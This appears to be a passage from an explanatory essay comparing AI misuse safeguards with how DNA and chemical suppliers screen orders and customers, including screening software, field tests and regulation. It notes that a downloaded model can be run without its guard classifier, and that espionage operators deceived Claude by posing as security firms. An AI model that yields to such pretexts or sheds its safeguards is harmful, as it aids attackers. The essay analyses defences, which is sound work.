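A company can limit these risks by using the smallest guard that works, deleting or locking up the examples, and protecting the guard as carefully as its main model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard that already combines measures against misuse with measures to keep outsiders from obtaining the model's weights. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss also applied to its open-weight guards, because it had added no biological or cybersecurity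 data when training them. That argument is sensible, but it applies only to guards that haven't learned anything new about the hazard.

### Guards around downloaded models

Like name lookup and account monitoring, a guard offers little protection once the generator's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the generator can run it without the guard, even if the guard is a probe included in the same download. This is easier than removing trained refusals, which takes some fine-tuning.

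An honest business that downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, might well add gpt-oss-safeguard or a similar classifier to keep its customers from misusing the service, but an attacker would leave it out.

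## Human gatekeepers: what DNA and chemical suppliers need to know

Companies that sell synthetic DNA or chemicals had to pick a few dangerous orders out of many ordinary ones long before language models had safeguards. Few of the people who handle these orders could make a weapon, so the knowledge they do need is some evidence of how much a person must know to recognize a dangerous order.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

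A customer sends a DNA supplier a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four nucleotides that make up DNA. The supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a file could spell out part of a dangerous virus. US guidance in the Federal Register (2023) uses the term "sequences of concern" for stretches that may contribute to disease or other harm, including when someone moves them into a different organism.

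In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers usually screen orders. Software first compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Small suppliers don't have to write their own software, because the non-profit IBBIS offers a free, open-source screening tool (*Closing the implementation gap*).

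Pure coincidence causes almost no false alarms. There are

$$4^{50}\approx 1.3\times 10^{30}$$

possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, so a random order would practically never match a database exactly, even one with billions of entries. The trouble comes from kinship. A dangerous bacterium shares many genes with its harmless relatives, and a researcher who orders one of those genes has ordered something that also occurs in the pathogen. UK guidance deals with this by excluding sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism.

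An expert reviews unclear matches. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that software can do most of the screening, but anything close to a match takes up the time of "a highly-paid employee". That employee has to work out what the sequence is, who wants it and whether they are allowed to have it. According to SecureDNA, a project that builds screening software, the cost of these reviews has deterred some suppliers from screening at all.

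| Step | Who or what does it | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Building the hazard list | Specialists in pathogens and toxins | What each sequence does, and which changes would leave it working |
| Comparing the order with the list | Software | Nothing beyond the list |
| Checking the customer | Sales or compliance staff | How to verify an identity, an employer and a permit |
| Reviewing an unclear match | A biologist | What the sequence does, and whether the stated use makes sense |

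The compliance staff need only the first two of the four levels of knowledge in the tarvelin example, the name and the fact that it is dangerous. The biologist needs to know what harm a piece of DNA could contribute to, but doesn't need the laboratory skill to turn it into a virus. The specialists who build the list probably need the most knowledge, because they have to judge which variants would still work.

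### Screening against a list that the supplier can't read

Adding a newly discovered threat to a public hazard list reveals it to everyone, so SecureDNA argues that suppliers can't use such a list to block new threats without giving out blueprints. Orders can also be confidential, since they may reveal a company's unpatented product. SecureDNA therefore proposes a cryptographic protocol that keeps both the list and the orders private.

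In simplified form, the supplier's software turns each short stretch of the order, $x$, into a number $H(x)$ and disguises it by raising it to a random power $r$. Separate servers hold a secret key $k$. They raise the disguised number to the power $k$ without learning what it stands for, and the supplier's software then removes the disguise:

$$H(x)\;\to\;H(x)^r\;\to\;H(x)^{rk}\;\to\;H(x)^k.$$

The hazard database stores only the number $H(y)^k$ for each hazardous stretch $y$. If the supplier's result matches one of them, the order contains a listed stretch. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backward from a result to the sequence.

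A small example with the prime 23 shows how the steps work. Let $H(x)=2$, $r=7$ and $k=3$, and take all remainders after division by 23. The supplier computes $2^7$ and sends the remainder, 13. The servers compute $13^3$ and return the remainder, 12. The supplier then removes the disguise by raising 12 to the eighth power, which leaves a remainder of 8. That equals $2^3$, the database entry for this stretch.

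The supplier's staff can therefore catch a hazard they have never heard of. But this comparison finds only exact matches, because changing one letter of the sequence produces an unrelated number. Specialists have to predict which altered versions would still work and add them to the list before an order arrives. SecureDNA tries to keep this work manageable by choosing a few essential pieces of each hazard, along with variants that it predicts would do the same job.

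It would be hard to do the same for a chatbot, because no list could contain every way to ask how long to soak beetle wing cases in warm oil. The method might work for chemical structures, since the software that looks up a substance's names can convert each structure to a standard form.

### Field tests of DNA suppliers

In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by mail order, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* attributes the sale to inadequate vetting by the supplier and counts it among the episodes that prompted the industry to develop common screening rules. The fragment was 78 nucleotides long. The 2010 US guidance asked suppliers to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more, so a supplier could have followed it and still shipped the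 fragment.

In a much larger test in 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge. Thirty-six shipped the DNA.

That is a dismal result, but it doesn't show which step failed. The software may have failed to recognize the sequences as hazardous, or a reviewer may have recognized them and decided that biosecurity researchers were acceptable customers. A better test would vary the sequences and the customer separately, by ordering the same hazardous and harmless sequences from an established laboratory and from an unknown private buyer.

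Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies only to suppliers that screen, the share of all suppliers that would catch a dangerous order is

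$$0.80\times 0.90=0.72.$$

A buyer who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28 percent of the time. This helps explain another of their targets, that it should be hard for anyone to find out which suppliers are weak.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

The reporter and the MIT team ordered DNA from known viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software would recognize proteins that AI had rewritten. Design tools can propose a protein with a new sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape as the original and perhaps do the same thing. The Microsoft-led team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers.

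Thousands of these variants got past the software. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on the tests and repairs, according to *The Paraphrase Project* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's authors. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the repaired tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

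The 97 percent covers the variants judged most likely to keep their harmful function. That is a sensible group to count, because a variant that no longer works, like a confabulated recipe, does little damage if missed. But that judgment also came from software. Nobody made the proteins, so the tools could miss more or less than 3 percent of the truly dangerous variants.

A small group of specialists found the weakness and fixed it, and everyone who used the updated tools benefited. The suppliers' staff didn't need to learn any protein design, but the specialists had to understand the hazard very well and look for the weakness before an attacker did.

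All the variants also descended from proteins that someone had already listed as hazards. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, considers predicting harmful proteins that people might create in the future a significant challenge. Comparison with known hazards can't be relied on for a protein that resembles none of them. Monrad and colleagues say that the abilities of AI agents may also make many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs.

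### The rules for DNA suppliers

US screening rules have moved toward shorter sequences and a broader definition of hazard. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the 2024 federal framework. From April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers were to compare orders of 200 or more nucleotides with lists of controlled agents. From October 2026, they were to screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, look for harmful sequences that don't come from a listed agent, and try to detect short pieces that could be assembled into something dangerous.

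The second stage would have required suppliers to recognize what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, which is much harder. Less than two weeks before it was due to start, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this. President Trump had already ordered a replacement for the whole framework in May 2025.

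The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main provisions. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It also covers new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and must not run any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized.

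The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will also test suppliers and screening programs instead of accepting their assurances. It will take over the hardest intellectual work, maintaining the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so suppliers will need less expertise to decide what is dangerous. But if NIST leaves something out, every certified supplier may miss it, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out these duties.

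Privately funded buyers are exempt, and they account for an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would help close this gap. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

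Experts welcomed the new policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily summary of coverage in Science. Esvelt warned that someone could still divide an order among suppliers and stay below the 50-nucleotide limit. This is the DNA version of decomposition, and more knowledge of biology wouldn't help a supplier that receives only one harmless-looking piece. Gronvall was concerned that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

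Records can help with split orders after the fact. GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks for a legal duty to keep order and sequence data, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even if no single sequence looked alarming. The signatories add that people are less likely to attempt misuse if they know they can be traced.

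The UK relies on guidance issued in October 2024, which applies to all suppliers and users but isn't law. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, customers should declare any sequences of concern in their orders, and suppliers should verify the customer's identity every time. They should also ask customers to update their details every 18 months and, for some organisms, to prove they are legally authorized to have the sequence.

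The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is a proposed EU-wide regulation. The Commission argues that differing or missing national rules raise costs for suppliers and weaken prevention. IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) says the regulation would make screening mandatory and require suppliers to verify who their customers are and why they need "biotechnology products of concern". White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the proposal covers benchtop machines and would set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

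### Chemicals: lists, licenses and warning signs

Chemical suppliers also work with lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member countries, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with chemicals that have few uses besides weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, a poison gas used to make plastics. Governments must declare production above certain amounts and accept inspections.

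Some entries describe a family of molecules by its structure. A sales clerk can't tell from a product's name whether it belongs to the family, so a chemist or a computer program has to decide in advance and mark the product in the company's catalog.

The schedules can also lag far behind the weapons. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but member countries added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, but a clerk can't apply that rule by checking a catalog, because it depends on what the buyer intends.

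The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the EU to coordinate export controls. Its members agree to require a license for exports of listed chemicals, equipment and organisms. They also require one for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may want them for chemical or biological weapons. The group's lists also cover synthetic DNA, but a country can adopt them for exports without changing its domestic rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that Singapore's export law covers synthetic DNA, while its law on domestic use still lists only natural pathogens.

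Shops follow different laws, mostly about homemade explosives. EU Regulation 2019/1148 bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration, unless the country issues licenses and the buyer has one. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12 percent. Either a cashier who reads the label or the till itself can enforce that limit. A business customer has to show identification and state its trade and the intended use, and the seller keeps the record for 18 months.

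The regulation also covers chemicals that anyone may buy but whose sale can be suspicious, and sellers must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. They should consider whether a customer:

- seems unclear about what the product is for, or can't explain it plausibly
- wants an unusual quantity, concentration or combination of products
- refuses to show identification
- insists on an unusual form of payment, such as a large amount of cash

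Companies must make sure that their sales staff know which products the rules cover and what their duties are, but they don't have to teach them how to make a bomb. Most of the warning signs concern the customer's behavior, and staff can judge whether a quantity is unusual mainly from experience of what gardeners, cleaners or hairdressers normally buy.

The UK has similar rules under the Poisons Act 1972, which covers some poisons as well as explosives precursors. Members of the public need a license for the most dangerous products, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. The US has mostly relied on voluntary programs that teach shop staff similar warning signs.

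Even people who know no chemistry can use such signs. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and the freight company he had arranged to hold the delivery called the police. The chemical had many ordinary uses, but it was odd for a private individual to buy it and have it delivered that way. The FBI found that the student was planning a bombing, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

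Customer checks fail when the buyer has a convincing story. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, rented a farm before he bought several tonnes of fertilizer. Expertise in explosives would have given a supplier little more reason to suspect a farmer buying fertilizer. The operators of a 2025 espionage campaign deceived Claude in much the same way, by posing as legitimate security companies.

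### How well the comparison fits language models

Gatekeepers can evidently recognize many dangerous orders while knowing very little about how to carry out an attack. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it. But experts have given gatekeepers a list, software or a set of warning signs, which a hazard-filtered model lacks. A clerk who was never told which products were dangerous would probably sell most of them without question. Gatekeepers are more like a filtered model that has a separate safeguard built with knowledge of hazards, or that was taught some concept-level knowledge of them during refusal training.

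A supplier's ignorance also offers no protection by itself. A DNA supplier that misses a dangerous order makes what the customer asked for, because the customer's file contains all the necessary information. In the formula $H=m\times u$, usefulness $u$ is close to 1 for suppliers, so $H$ depends almost entirely on the miss rate $m$. This is like the case where a user pastes a technical document into the prompt, which is where a filtered model has the least advantage.

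The chemical warning signs suggest that a shop assistant may notice a bad order because it doesn't fit any normal use, even without knowing what abnormal use it does fit. The argument about filtering tends to overlook this kind of recognition. A filtered model that knew dye-making well could notice that warm oil is the wrong liquid for extracting the beetle's green pigment, even if it had never encountered tarvelin, because filters leave that kind of ordinary knowledge in place.

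An unusual request isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model that refused every odd request would refuse many hobbyists. A shop assistant asks what the product is for and can compare the answer with the customer's manner, papers and past purchases. A chatbot can ask too, but a typed explanation is easy to invent, and the company may know little more about the user than an email address and a card number.

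Suppliers also have more time to check a request. A DNA order usually takes days to make, so a customer may hardly notice if a biologist spends an afternoon reviewing it, and the supplier can hold the order until a university confirms that the customer works there. A chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds. An AI company could hold the few requests that its guard rates most suspicious for a specialist to review, but false alarms are so common that most of the people waiting would be chemists and biologists with ordinary questions.
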